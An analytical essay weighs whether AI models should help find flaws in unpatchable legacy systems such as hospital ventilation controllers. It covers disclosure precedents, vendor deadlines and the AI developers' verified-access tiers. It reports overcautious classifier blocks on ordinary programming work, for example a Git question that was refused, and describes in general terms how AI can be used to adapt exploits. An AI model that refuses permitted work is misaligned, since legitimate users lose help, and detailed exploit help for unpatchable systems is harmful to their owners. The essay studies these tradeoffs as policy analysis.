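Refusal by the strongest models delays attackers. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. This time is valuable for maintained software, because defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers get equally good tools. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders for this reason, and Fasano and colleagues report more than 10,000 flaws found with it in critical software.

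Four to seven months is worth much less to the owner of an unpatchable system. The owner could use the time to isolate or replace the controller, but a hospital may need longer than that just to approve the funding. The controller might stay in service for another ten years, and attackers could use the better model for nearly all of that time.

The delay from a refusal matters most for flaws that only the best models can find. A subtle mistake in well-studied code may stay hidden until open-weight models can find it too. Old devices tend to have simpler mistakes that fewer people have looked for, so a weaker model may already be able to find them.

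The controller may also have many flaws. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of possible flaws that its models have found in open-source software, which stood at 37,966 on November 2. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% as real. Maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, so even supported software is accumulating known flaws faster than people can fix them. If an abandoned controller is similarly full of flaws, a particular one that a model declines to reveal may well stay hidden, as Rescorla expected, but an attacker who wants to stop the hospital's fans can use any other serious flaw. Rescorla's inequality applies to one flaw at a time, so it overstates how much withholding one protects a device that has dozens.

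The better argument for refusing is that many would-be attackers have little skill. In September 2026 Forescout used AI to adapt existing exploits to programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery. It worked, but required heavy involvement from the researchers and more than $500 in model usage. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* describes this as impractical for criminals but still a concern when governments are the attackers. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* quotes Forescout's report as saying that "substantial barriers remain". Forescout also expected the cost and required expertise to fall as models improve.

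For now, a model that refuses to write exploits for legacy systems that cannot be patched probably stops some people. Refusing to point out flaws stops fewer, because cheaper models can already point them out.

Blanco relays the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's assessment that, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is mildly reassuring, but a month is a short time, and victims rarely learn which model an attacker used.

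Open-weight models reduce the harm of refusal as well as its benefit, since the hospital engineer could use one too. But the engineer may find this harder than a determined attacker would. The hospital may not allow staff to upload its files to an unfamiliar service, and may have nobody who can tell real flaws from false alarms. An engineer who knows ventilation better than firmware needs a model's help about as much as an unskilled attacker does, so a refusal that stops the attacker is likely to stop the engineer too.

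## What can an owner do about a flaw that cannot be patched?

A refusal harms the hospital engineer only if knowing the flaw would change how the hospital protects its ventilation controller. Owners have several ways to protect a device they cannot patch. Some also stop attacks on flaws that nobody has found yet, while others work only if the owner knows what the flaw is.

The case for help is that an owner who doesn't know what the flaw is has to use broad protections, which often remove functions the hospital needs. An engineer who knows the flaw is in the controller's settings page, for example, can block that page and leave the fan alarms connected. Makers of supported products often publish this kind of advice with their patches. Nobody will publish it for an abandoned controller unless a researcher happens to study one, so the model may be the engineer's only source.

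### Protections that work against unknown flaws

Owners cannot protect equipment they have forgotten about. In a 2026 commentary, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy says organizations keep using end-of-life products because they don't know they have them, fear breaking something, or are deterred by the cost of a replacement. Owners can make an inventory without knowing about any flaw. According to Lee, old equipment is easy to identify because it produces recognizable network traffic.

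IMDRF (2023), an international group of medical device regulators, recommends that hospitals record when support for each device ends, how it connects to the network and which software components it contains. The component list is especially useful for old devices. If someone publishes a flaw in a widely used component, the hospital can check whether its equipment contains it. Hospitals normally get the list from the manufacturer, but they can't if the manufacturer has closed. An AI model could then compile at least part of the list by analyzing the device's firmware.

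Network segmentation means dividing a network so that a device can exchange data only with the machines it needs. This suits operational technology because, as Lee notes, such equipment often connects to only a few other systems. The hospital puts the controller on a small, separate network and lists the machines that may contact it. An intruder who takes over a computer at the reception desk then cannot reach the controller. The engineer setting this up needs to know which machines the controller exchanges data with, but does not need to know about its flaws.

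The weak point is the machines on the list. If an intruder takes over the workstation staff use to adjust the ventilation, the network will deliver the intruder's commands too. Segmentation can also interfere with care. IMDRF tells manufacturers not to rely on segmentation or firewalls alone, because these create extra work, may affect patients, and reduce the benefit of connecting a device to clinical records. John Riggi of the American Hospital Association told Healthcare Dive that there is a "constant tension" between securing old devices, the economics of keeping them, and the need to have them on the network for urgent care.

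A complete disconnection, or air gap, should protect better still, but Lee warns that staff and contractors often breach air gaps to save time. They install a temporary link to transfer data, or a wireless connection for a short-term repair, and leave it in place. People even find ways around data diodes, devices that physically limit data to one direction. An owner with an air gap still has to check for new connections.

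Monitoring can reveal such connections, as well as attacks that get past the other protections. Many old devices cannot run monitoring software, so IMDRF suggests watching the traffic that enters and leaves them. A ventilation controller probably sends nearly the same messages every day, so a command from an unfamiliar computer stands out even if nobody knows which flaw it targets. However, monitoring only raises an alarm, so it does little for a hospital with nobody on duty at night to respond.

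### Protections that depend on the flaw

Old devices often run services that nobody uses, such as a web page for changing settings from another building. The owner can switch off such a service or, if the device has no setting for that, use a firewall to block the network port it listens on. The owner can do this without knowing of any flaw. If the flaw is in a service the owner does use, the owner has to decide whether the service is worth the risk. Making that decision requires knowing which service is flawed and roughly what the flaw would let an attacker do, but it doesn't require an exploit.

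Virtual patching requires more detail. A firewall in front of the device reads the content of each incoming message and blocks any that match a known attack. Lee recommends combining this with segmentation, so that only trusted machines can contact the device and the firewall also checks what they send. (Lee's employer, Cisco, sells such firewalls.)

Suppose the controller crashes when it receives a device name longer than 64 characters. A good rule blocks every message with a name over that limit, because a rule that blocks only one recorded attack will miss another that uses a different long name. To write the good rule, the engineer has to know why the code fails, which means locating the specific flaw, the third rung of the ladder. To check that the rule works, the engineer also needs a harmless test message that would trigger the fault, which is close to a proof of concept.

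Owners of common products rarely write such rules, because firewall companies supply them for published flaws. Those companies have little reason to write rules for an obscure controller. Lee points out that even custom-built systems almost certainly contain common components, so existing rules may cover some of the controller's flaws. For a flaw in the controller's own code, a virtual patch is possible only if somebody finds the flaw and describes it in detail. If a model refuses to analyze that code, the engineer loses a protection they could not otherwise have.

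As a partial substitute for blocking known attacks, the engineer can set the firewall to allow only the commands the hospital uses, such as reading a temperature or changing a fan speed. To do this, the engineer needs an explanation of the controller's messages but doesn't need to know its flaws. This method fails if the flaw is in one of the permitted commands.

### Paying for a replacement

Replacing the controller with a supported model removes the problem, and the engineer can recommend the replacement without knowing the flaw. But the replacement needs funding, and a finance committee may be more willing to approve it after seeing a test unit stop its fans than after hearing that old equipment is risky.

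The price of the device is only part of the cost. MITRE's *Managing Legacy Medical Device Cybersecurity Risks* (2023), which the US Food and Drug Administration commissioned, also mentions building work, network management and staff training. Hospitals buy equipment on fixed schedules and keep it as long as it works. Some poorer hospitals have to choose between using an insecure device and not offering the treatment at all. Proof of a flaw would alert these hospitals to the danger, but they would still lack the money to remove it.

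MITRE also found that hospitals and manufacturers lack the data to compare the risks and costs of keeping old devices with those of replacing them. An audit would supply one missing fact, but the hospital would still need to know what a replacement costs and how a device failure would affect patients. IMDRF lists 12 questions for a hospital considering whether to keep a device after its support ends. They cover money, expertise, possible harm to patients and whether the device is useful without a network connection, and a hospital could answer all 12 without knowing of a particular flaw.

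Replacing a flawed device does not always take it out of service. According to MITRE, hospitals may sell their old devices to smaller hospitals that are less able to manage the risk. The earlier argument for silence depends on the number of vulnerable machines falling as owners replace them, and resale slows that decline.

### WannaCry and Windows XP

On May 12, 2017, a program called WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers worldwide, locked them and displayed a ransom demand. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services in the National Health Service (NHS). Officials estimated that the NHS cancelled about 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. No NHS organization reported that the attack had harmed a patient.

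In the NHS, WannaCry was mainly a failure to install an available patch. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched two months before the attack. Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer patched, ran on only about 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment and accounted for a minority of the problems. The XP machines therefore only partly support Lee's use of WannaCry as a warning about unsupported systems.

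Some of the XP machines were built into medical equipment, such as MRI scanners, that hospitals could not update themselves. The National Audit Office concluded that trusts could have protected this equipment by isolating it from the rest of the network, though staff might then have had to do some tasks by hand. Isolation could cause the kind of disruption seen during the WannaCry attack, when some hospitals could not send MRI scans to the doctors treating the patients because diagnostic equipment was infected or staff had disconnected it as a precaution.

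Knowing about the flaw might have allowed narrower protection. WannaCry exploited the part of Windows that computers use to share files. A hospital that knew this could have blocked file sharing to a scanner and kept its other connections, provided the scanner did not need file sharing to deliver its images. This example supports having models help with such analysis, since the detail would have let the hospital keep more of the scanner's functions.

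But many trusts did not act on warnings they had already received. The government wrote to them in 2014 to say they needed firm plans to stop using Windows XP. In March and April 2017, NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, sent alerts asking them to install a free Windows 7 patch that would have stopped WannaCry. It had also inspected security at 88 trusts, all of which failed, but it had no power to make them improve. A detailed finding from an AI model could also go unused in a hospital where nobody has the time or authority to act on it.

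The National Audit Office also found that better management of internet-facing firewalls would have protected trusts whether or not they had installed the patch. This general advice would have applied to Windows XP as well as Windows 7. Microsoft issued a patch for Windows XP immediately after the attack. Like Siemens with its building devices, Microsoft had been able to fix the flaw but had chosen not to.

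### What the US government tells its own agencies

Lee's second example, a 2023 break-in at a US federal agency, is also a mixed case. CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Adobe ColdFusion CVE-2023-26360 for Initial Access to Government Servers* (2023) describes attacks on two web servers running Adobe's ColdFusion software. One ran the 2016 version, which had reached end of life, and the other ran the 2021 version, for which Adobe had issued a fix. Federal agencies had until April 5 to install the fix, according to Help Net Security's *CISA*, a news report on the break-in, but the second server was still vulnerable in June.

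Monitoring software alerted the agency that someone might be exploiting a ColdFusion flaw, and staff took the 2016 server off the network within 24 hours. The intruders seem to have been exploring the network, and CISA found no evidence that they stole data or reached other machines. The software probably detected the attack because the flaw was already public, so knowing about a flaw can improve monitoring even without a patch.

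In February 2026 CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to remove unsupported edge devices, such as routers and firewalls at the boundary of a network. CISA, the FBI and the NCSC say state-backed attackers use these devices to get into the supported systems behind them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate* sets out the deadlines. Agencies had three months to report which devices on a CISA list they owned. They have 12 months to remove the listed devices, 18 months to remove all other unsupported edge devices, and 24 months to set up a process for replacing devices before their support ends. Agencies also pay most of the cost.

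CISA has ordered federal agencies to remove routers that are no longer supported, whether or not anyone has found a flaw in them. CISA's acting director said in HSToday's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Strengthen Edge Device Security* that unsupported devices "should never remain on enterprise networks". The order supports the view that owners can act on general advice, but it exempts operational technology, so it would not cover a ventilation controller even in a federal hospital.

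CISA moves much faster when it knows of a specific flaw. *ED 25-03*, its 2025 emergency directive, named two flaws that attackers were targeting in Cisco security devices. It required agencies to disconnect the unsupported models and upgrade any devices they kept. CISA hurried partly because of the attacks, but it could single out the right devices because it knew which flaws the attackers were targeting.

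A newer directive, from June 2026, makes the same connection between knowledge and speed. Agencies now set their patching deadlines by four factors, which Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, lists:

- whether outsiders can reach the system
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers have already used
- whether an attacker could automate the whole attack
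- whether a successful attack gives partial or total control

An agency has three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and must check whether anyone has already broken in. The least dangerous flaws can sometimes wait for the system's next major upgrade. Agencies have until about December 7, 2026, to start meeting these deadlines in every case. CISA (2026) said it made the change partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks.

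An agency that doesn't know the flaw can assess only the first factor, whether outsiders can reach the system. The directive therefore shows how much an owner's priorities can depend on details of the flaw. However, the guidance does not address flaws with no available patch, as the law firm Wiley notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). The owner of an unpatchable system can still make it harder to reach. Taking it off the internet can change the deadline, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

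### When general advice is enough for the hospital

The hospital engineer can do much to protect the controller before anyone examines its firmware. If the controller lacks the last update its maker released, installing that update would remove some known flaws. The engineer can then put the controller on a separate network, switch off unused services, and connect the maintenance contractor's remote link only while the contractor is working. Staff should also know how to run the fans by hand. A model could give all this advice without looking for flaws in the firmware.

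These measures also protect against many flaws at once, whereas a filter for the flaw the model found leaves any others open. This is the best reply to the case for help, and it is strongest if the fans can follow their schedule without a network connection. In that case, the hospital should disconnect the controller even if an audit finds no flaws, because an AI search can miss many, as Forescout's did.

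The reply is weaker if the controller has to stay connected. Suppose it sends an alarm to the control room when a fan fails, and patients on two floors depend on somebody seeing it. Segmentation leaves that link open, so the engineer needs to know whether an attacker could use it to stop the fans. An audit could show whether this is possible, and the hospital might then be able to keep the alarm and block only the dangerous messages.

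An audit could also help a hospital decide which devices to replace when it has hundreds of old ones and can afford to replace ten. The engineer can make a reasonable start without an audit by asking which devices outsiders can reach and which would endanger patients if they failed. If thirty devices look equally urgent, learning from an audit that five of them let anyone on the network take full control would make the choice much easier.

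The hospitals that most need protection may benefit least from an audit. A small hospital that cannot afford a new controller probably also has nobody who can write a firewall rule. It would need outside help to use a detailed finding, though it may be able to unplug a network cable on its own.

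## What have human researchers done with flaws nobody could fix?

Security researchers were finding flaws in abandoned products long before AI models could read firmware. Each time, they had to decide whom to tell and how much to publish. They have detailed rules for flaws that a manufacturer can fix, but much less guidance for flaws that nobody can fix.

### Why disclosure depends on a fix

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher privately tells a product's maker about a flaw and publishes it only after a fix or a set time. The wait lets the maker write a patch while few people know of the flaw, and the deadline gives it a reason to hurry. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) describes the purpose as reducing attackers' advantage while someone deals with the flaw.

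If the maker has closed, no one is left to write a patch before the deadline or to be pressured by it. CERT/CC also warns that announcing a problem without a specific remedy can give attackers the advantage until a remedy exists. For the hospital's ventilation controller, that advantage could persist until someone scraps the last unit.

CERT/CC's handbook, *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, warns that knowledge of a flaw can help attackers if the people running the system have no way to deal with the risk. A hospital that can isolate its controller can deal with the risk even without a patch. Publication therefore does less harm when owners can protect themselves and are likely to hear about the flaw.

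### What the rules say about abandoned products

CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists 21 common problems but does not include end-of-life products. The closest entries cover makers that the researcher cannot reach, that decline to act, or that stop replying. In each case, the researcher may publish alone or ask a coordinator, an outside body such as CERT/CC, to take over. The researcher has no further obligation to a maker that has declined to act.

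CERT/CC adds that hard-to-reach makers often become easier to contact after someone publishes a flaw or two. Publishing cannot work on a company that no longer exists, but it might work on Siemens, which could still fix its building devices.

Researchers may also say nothing. CERT/CC knows of no requirement that people who find flaws report them to the maker. If CERT/CC handles a case, it publishes the flaw after 45 days or another agreed period, with a remedy if there is one.

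The CVE Program runs the public catalog of known flaws. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), flaws should get a catalog number whether or not a fix exists, including flaws in end-of-life products. A record that covers only products that no longer receive fixes must carry the tag "unsupported-when-assigned".

Members of the CVE Program argued over whether to catalog flaws in discontinued products. According to the program's *End of Life Vulnerability Assignment Process* (2020), manufacturers objected that checking reports about these products was expensive and that customers should not be running the products anyway. Others replied that the flaws exist regardless and that users should know about them. Under the compromise, a manufacturer doesn't have to investigate or fix a flaw but cannot stop the program from cataloging it. The program's *Process for Assigning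 CVE IDs to End-of-Life (EOL) Products* explains that owners need to know both that they are vulnerable and that no patch is coming.

An attacker can filter the catalog by the tag to list flaws that will probably never get a fix, an example of Bostrom's attention hazard. The tag also misses many old devices, because it applies only if every affected product is unsupported. Kieback&Peter's flaws don't qualify because they affect five supported controllers as well as five unsupported ones. In mixed cases like this, the record doesn't have to list the old models, so an owner who searches for one may find nothing.

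The same document calls it unethical to hunt for flaws in end-of-life products to boost one's professional reputation. The objection is to the motive, so it doesn't cover a hospital engineer auditing the hospital's own controller.

### AMNESIA:33

In 2020, as part of Project Memoria, Forescout's researchers examined seven open-source TCP/IP stacks and found 33 new flaws in four of them. *AMNESIA:33*, the report by dos Santos, Dashevskyi and colleagues, estimated that the flaws affected more than 150 manufacturers and millions of devices. About a fifth of the device models the researchers identified were building equipment, such as fire alarms and ventilation systems.

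The researchers reported the flaws to CERT/CC and government agencies in the United States, Germany and Japan. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, helped find and contact projects that had copied the flawed software. The researchers gave the agencies their list of suspected manufacturers but published only a few examples from it, along with a short description of each flaw. Attackers could therefore learn what was wrong with the software, but had to work out for themselves which products contained it.

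Four projects issued official patches. Three older ones, the original uIP, Contiki and picoTCP, had issued none when the report came out. The researchers believed all three had reached end of life, though anyone could still download them. The lack of a patch mattered most for uIP, because 125 of the 158 manufacturers on the researchers' list appeared to use some version of it. Some manufacturers and projects that relied on the unpatched code wrote their own patches.

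CISA's *Multiple Embedded TCP/IP Stacks* named 13 more companies that had published advisories about their own products. For the three abandoned projects, CISA could offer only general advice, such as keeping devices off the internet and behind firewalls.

The report describes a backup power supply that could no longer be patched. The company that sold it used a network card from a second company. The card ran a third company's operating system, which included the flawed networking software. The third company went out of business, so even if someone patched the networking software, the patch would never reach the power supply. Dos Santos and colleagues left out all the companies' names because the equipment was so critical.

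Leaving out the names made it harder for attackers to find the power supplies, but it also kept hospitals or factories that owned one from learning from the report that theirs was affected. They depended on the manufacturer or one of the agencies to tell them. CISA knew of no public exploits aimed at the flaws, but it was giving early notice, so the lack of known exploits is weak evidence that withholding the names worked.

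### The car key and the court order

Many cars will not start unless they detect a chip in the key. Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Barış Ege found serious weaknesses in one such chip, Megamos Crypto, which several large carmakers used. Fully fixing them would have required new hardware in both the keys and the cars, so they were permanent in most cars already on the road.

The researchers told the chip's manufacturer in late 2012, about nine months before they planned to present their paper. Volkswagen and the defense company Thales then went to the High Court in London. The companies proposed publishing a version without the most sensitive material, but the researchers declined. In June 2013 the court temporarily barred them from publishing the details. The paper appeared in August 2015, after the two sides agreed to remove one sentence.

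The delay gave carmakers two years to choose better chips for new models. It did much less for existing cars, since most cars stay on the road far longer than two years. The researchers had worked out how the chip operates from a key-programming tool already in circulation, so a criminal could have started with the same tool.

Car owners needed to know only that the chip was weak, so that they could fit a steering lock, and not the mathematics behind it. The carmakers therefore had a reasonable case for a shorter paper, though other researchers would have needed most of the detail to check the result. The dispute kept the whole paper back for two years, and removing a single sentence was enough to settle it.

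### The train brakes

American freight trains carry a device on the last car that exchanges radio messages with the locomotive and can apply the brakes. In 2012 the researcher Neil Smith told the US government's industrial security team that the radio link did not properly check who was sending a command, so an outsider could stop a train.

The flaw was in the shared protocol that the devices use to communicate, so no single manufacturer could fix it. Smith has said the railroad industry's association treated the danger as theoretical. Another researcher, Eric Reuter, independently found the same flaw and spoke about it publicly in 2018. CISA published its advisory in July 2025 and credited both researchers. By then the industry was planning to replace the equipment, but trains still used the old link.

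This case is the best evidence against quiet reporting. In the thirteen years between Smith's report and the advisory, a second person found the flaw independently. Secrecy may still have prevented some attacks, since CISA reported no known exploitation. But railroads could have replaced a lot of equipment in that time, and private warnings did not persuade them to.

Reuter's talk came seven years before the advisory, so publication did not obviously persuade them either. Fixing a flaw in a shared protocol requires the whole industry to pay for new equipment, and a researcher's deadline has little effect on whether it does.

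### Anthropic's deadlines

AI developers now find flaws themselves, and far more of them than human researchers did. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws the company finds in open-source software and in other software it has permission to examine. It does not set rules for customers who find flaws with Claude, because separate restrictions cover their use of the model.

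Anthropic currently allows 90 days before it publishes a flaw. For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, it aims to publish after 30 days if they are of critical or high severity and after 45 days otherwise, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. It generally holds back the full technical details for 30 days after a patch, so that users have time to install it. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days.

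According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company changed its deadlines because it now sees two parties finding the same flaw more often as models improve. The old deadlines were based on the assumption that this would be rare.

According to the announcement, some fixes take longer, for example because the software is difficult to roll out, as with critical infrastructure, or because the mistake can be corrected only by changing a shared technical specification. Anthropic will work out a timeline for these with the vendor. The policy also lets a maintainer who is making progress ask for 14 more days. Both provisions help only if there is a vendor or maintainer to talk to.

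Anthropic's policy has no separate rule for software that nobody maintains. Anthropic would presumably treat a flaw in such software like any other unanswered report. After 15 days without a reply, it aims to pass the finding to an outside coordinator, and it publishes when the 30 or 45 days run out. The policy allows exceptions for a "compelling security-related reason" and for unusually complex repairs. A flaw in hospital equipment that nobody can patch might qualify, but the policy does not explicitly cover that case.

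By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and had not replied about the other 1,452. About 12% of the flaws, 629, were known to be patched. Some of the reports were only a few days old. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the flaws to maintainers without an independent check, so some may not be real. Even so, if one in ten of the unanswered reports concerned abandoned software, about 145 flaws with no prospect of an official fix would be heading for publication.

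Anthropic has already let some deadlines pass. It is giving maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago and has not yet published. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws have already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one. A maintainer who has no time to write a patch will not write one because the deadline is shorter.

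Patches for open-source code may also never reach old devices that contain it, as with the backup power supply. Anthropic can extend the 30-day wait before it publishes technical details if a patch is unusually difficult to install. But a device that will never receive the patch will still be vulnerable when the details are published, however long the wait.

While a finding is still private, Anthropic posts a hash of it, a short code calculated from its text. Anthropic can later use the hash to prove that it hasn't altered the finding. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw to attackers, but it doesn't warn the system's owners either.

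### Google's deadlines

Project Zero, Google's team that looks for software flaws, is moving in the same direction more slowly. Under the schedule in Silvanovich (2026), *Policy and Disclosure*, the team now publishes 90 days after it reports a flaw. The period drops to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. The team publishes on the deadline whether or not a fix exists, and it no longer allows an extra 30 days for users to install a patch.

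Google applies the same deadline to flaws of every severity, because severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. When Google consulted manufacturers, they warned that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. Google decided to shorten the deadline in stages so that manufacturers could learn to work faster, but this doesn't help when the manufacturer has closed.

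Silvanovich tells hardware manufacturers to plan protections other than patches, since attackers may find a flaw first. Project Zero has also made rare exceptions to its deadlines, including for the processor design flaws Spectre and Meltdown, and will continue to do so.

Both companies are responding to a rise in p, the chance of rediscovery in Rescorla's inequality. A higher p makes secrecy less useful. For software with a working maintainer, that is a good reason to publish sooner, because the deadline can speed up the patch. It is a weaker reason for an unpatchable device, because owners will have no patch to install. In the earlier invented example, publishing a flaw with no fix reduced expected harm only if p was above 90%.

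### What carries over to a model

A human researcher finds a flaw, tells the owner or maker, and then publishes, but can stop after any step. A model in a private chat controls only whether it looks for the flaw and whether it tells the user. The user then decides whether anyone else hears about it. The model cannot hold the hospital engineer to a deadline, and it will probably never learn whether the hospital isolated the controller.

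CERT/CC describes disclosure as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". In a chat, the user has to answer most of those questions. If the engineer protects one controller and tells nobody, other hospitals with the same type of controller stay exposed without knowing it. An AI model could suggest that the engineer report the finding to CERT/CC or CISA, which could warn those hospitals.

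The work of human researchers offers little support for refusing to analyze systems that cannot be patched. The Forescout researchers expected many devices with these stacks to be past their end of life, and examined the software anyway. The Megamos dispute was about what to publish, and the train case was about who would act on the warning. The search for the flaw was not the main complaint in either case.

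But human practice doesn't support telling everyone who asks, either. Coordinated disclosure starts with someone who can fix the flaw or help protect against it. The hospital engineer can do that, but the stranger with a downloaded file may not be able to. If the stranger is an attacker, a private answer is in one respect worse than publication, because publication would inform owners at the same time.

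The researchers in these cases could also take months to decide what to leave out. Forescout could consult four agencies about which manufacturers to contact, and the two sides in the Megamos case had two years to agree on one sentence. A model has to make a similar choice while the user waits, usually with only the file and the request to judge from.

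## What do AI developers' rules allow today?

A model that has only a file and a five-word request cannot tell the hospital engineer from an attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI each try to solve part of this problem before the conversation starts, through a trusted access program that relaxes a model's security restrictions for users whose identity and work the company has checked. What the engineer can find out about the ventilation controller therefore depends partly on whether the hospital has joined such a program.

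### Anthropic's three tiers

In early October 2026, Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* listed what all users could do with the company's generally available models: review code, patch known flaws and look for new ones in their own source code. Anthropic's classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations, might block other security work, such as checking that an exploit works.

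Anthropic has since shortened the list. It still includes reviewing code and patching known issues, but no longer includes looking for flaws. This may only be a change in wording, since people review code largely to find its flaws. But if the classifiers block a user's search for flaws, the user can no longer cite a sentence that allows it.

Such a user can apply to the verification program. It used to offer a single level of access, and since October it has had three:

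| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, ranking and confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks, exploit development | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized test attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organizations, for up to 25 users | None |

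Anthropic says Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, and that operating such infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organization for Specialized Access, the highest tier. A hospital would therefore not qualify for that tier just because it runs a ventilation controller. Specialized Access is for teams that stage authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and the networks banks use to transfer money. Anthropic reviews each application for it in depth with the US government, and applicants have to explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access.

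Higher tiers have stricter security requirements. For Defense Access, an organization must confirm that its staff sign in with more than a password and that, at least every seven days, it replaces its API keys, which are the passwords programs use to reach the model. From December 15, 2026, it will also need a sign-in method that fake websites cannot intercept, such as a physical security key. Red Team Access also requires background checks and devices controlled by the organization. A hospital's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, would also have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

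Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks and physical damage. Read literally, the ban might rule out a test in which the engineer sends a message to see whether it stops the fans. Anthropic presumably has real attacks in mind, and testing a spare controller on a workbench endangers nobody, but the list makes no exception for such tests.

Most members must also let Anthropic keep their data to check for misuse, which may help it catch someone who lied on the application. This also leaves another record of any unfixable flaw outside the hospital until Anthropic deletes the data.

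These tiers reach many more people than Anthropic's first arrangement did. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organizations. By August, it was offering that model's successor in a security product and planning to expand the verification program, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). An individual with a paid account can now apply to use Mythos models with relaxed safeguards.

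### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI calls its program Daybreak. Users without approval can have OpenAI's models review code and help patch it. Daybreak Blue, which is open to both individuals and organizations, also allows work such as ranking reported flaws and analyzing malware. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and controlled research into new flaws, and individuals cannot apply for it.

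Daybreak users may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy also bans dual-use work, which can help both defenders and attackers, if the user has malicious intent, lacks authorization or exceeds it.

A user with Blue approval gets fewer refusals from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user's organization has Red approval. This is probably because Astra is the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The restriction may matter little to the owner of an old controller, because weaker models can already find simple flaws.

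OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses to the same request vary with the user's access. In its example, the user asks for a proof of concept for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The default system either blocks the chat or declines to write an exploit and offers other help, such as a scanner that identifies vulnerable versions and rules for detecting attacks in server logs. The version for verified defenders writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. If the user asks for the same attack on a live website, that version declines and offers to check systems the user's organization owns. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for specialists, complies with that request.

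React's developers had already fixed the flaw in this example, and the safer alternatives partly depend on such a fix. The hospital could still use rules for spotting attacks. A version scanner would be less useful, since it mainly finds machines that need an update, and advice to upgrade is useless if the controller's maker has closed.

### Complaints about blocked work

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a block on what looks like an ordinary programming question. In April 2026 Helton asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to pick out interesting patterns in some new settings for Git, which programmers use to track changes to their code. The tool returned an error saying the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. Helton applied to the verification program and was accepted a few days later.

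Helton also thought the admission checks were not very robust. If so, the program at that time was too lenient with applicants as well as too strict with a harmless question. One user's experience cannot show how common either mistake was, and Anthropic has since introduced the tiers.

In an older version of its help page, Anthropic admitted that it would sometimes turn down eligible applicants by mistake and that approved users might still have legitimate work blocked. It said it was working to reduce both problems. Rejected applicants can now reapply after seven days.

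Approved users of OpenAI's models run into refusals too. OpenAI's troubleshooting advice lists several reasons, including that a request may be too ambiguous to complete safely. "What is wrong with this?" seems likely to count as too ambiguous. The engineer could report the block, describe the task and say whether the hospital owns the system. But OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed identity check or give details of the checks behind it.

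OpenAI's verification process also had a technical fault. After correcting it, the company removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and apologized. Those users have to apply again and may not be approved. A hospital could lose access to its model this way halfway through an audit.

### What the models' guiding documents add

The access programs determine which restrictions apply to a user. Within those restrictions, a model still has to judge individual requests, and both companies publish documents about how it should.

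Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, absolutely forbids the model to help anyone attack critical infrastructure. That ban is for flagrant cases, and a request to analyze old firmware isn't one. For unclear requests, the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might send the same message and asking which response would be best for all of them. Claude should withhold some help even if only one person in a million would misuse it, because the harm could be so great, but it can give other help even if most of the people asking mean harm, because they could do little damage with it. Help with a flaw in a ventilation controller falls between these extremes, where the constitution leaves the decision to Claude's judgment.

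The constitution also lists factors to weigh, including how severe and reversible the harm would be and how much Claude's help adds to what is freely available. The harm from leaking a flaw is harder to reverse when no one can patch it. But Claude's help adds less as downloadable models get better at finding the same flaws, which increasingly favors answering.

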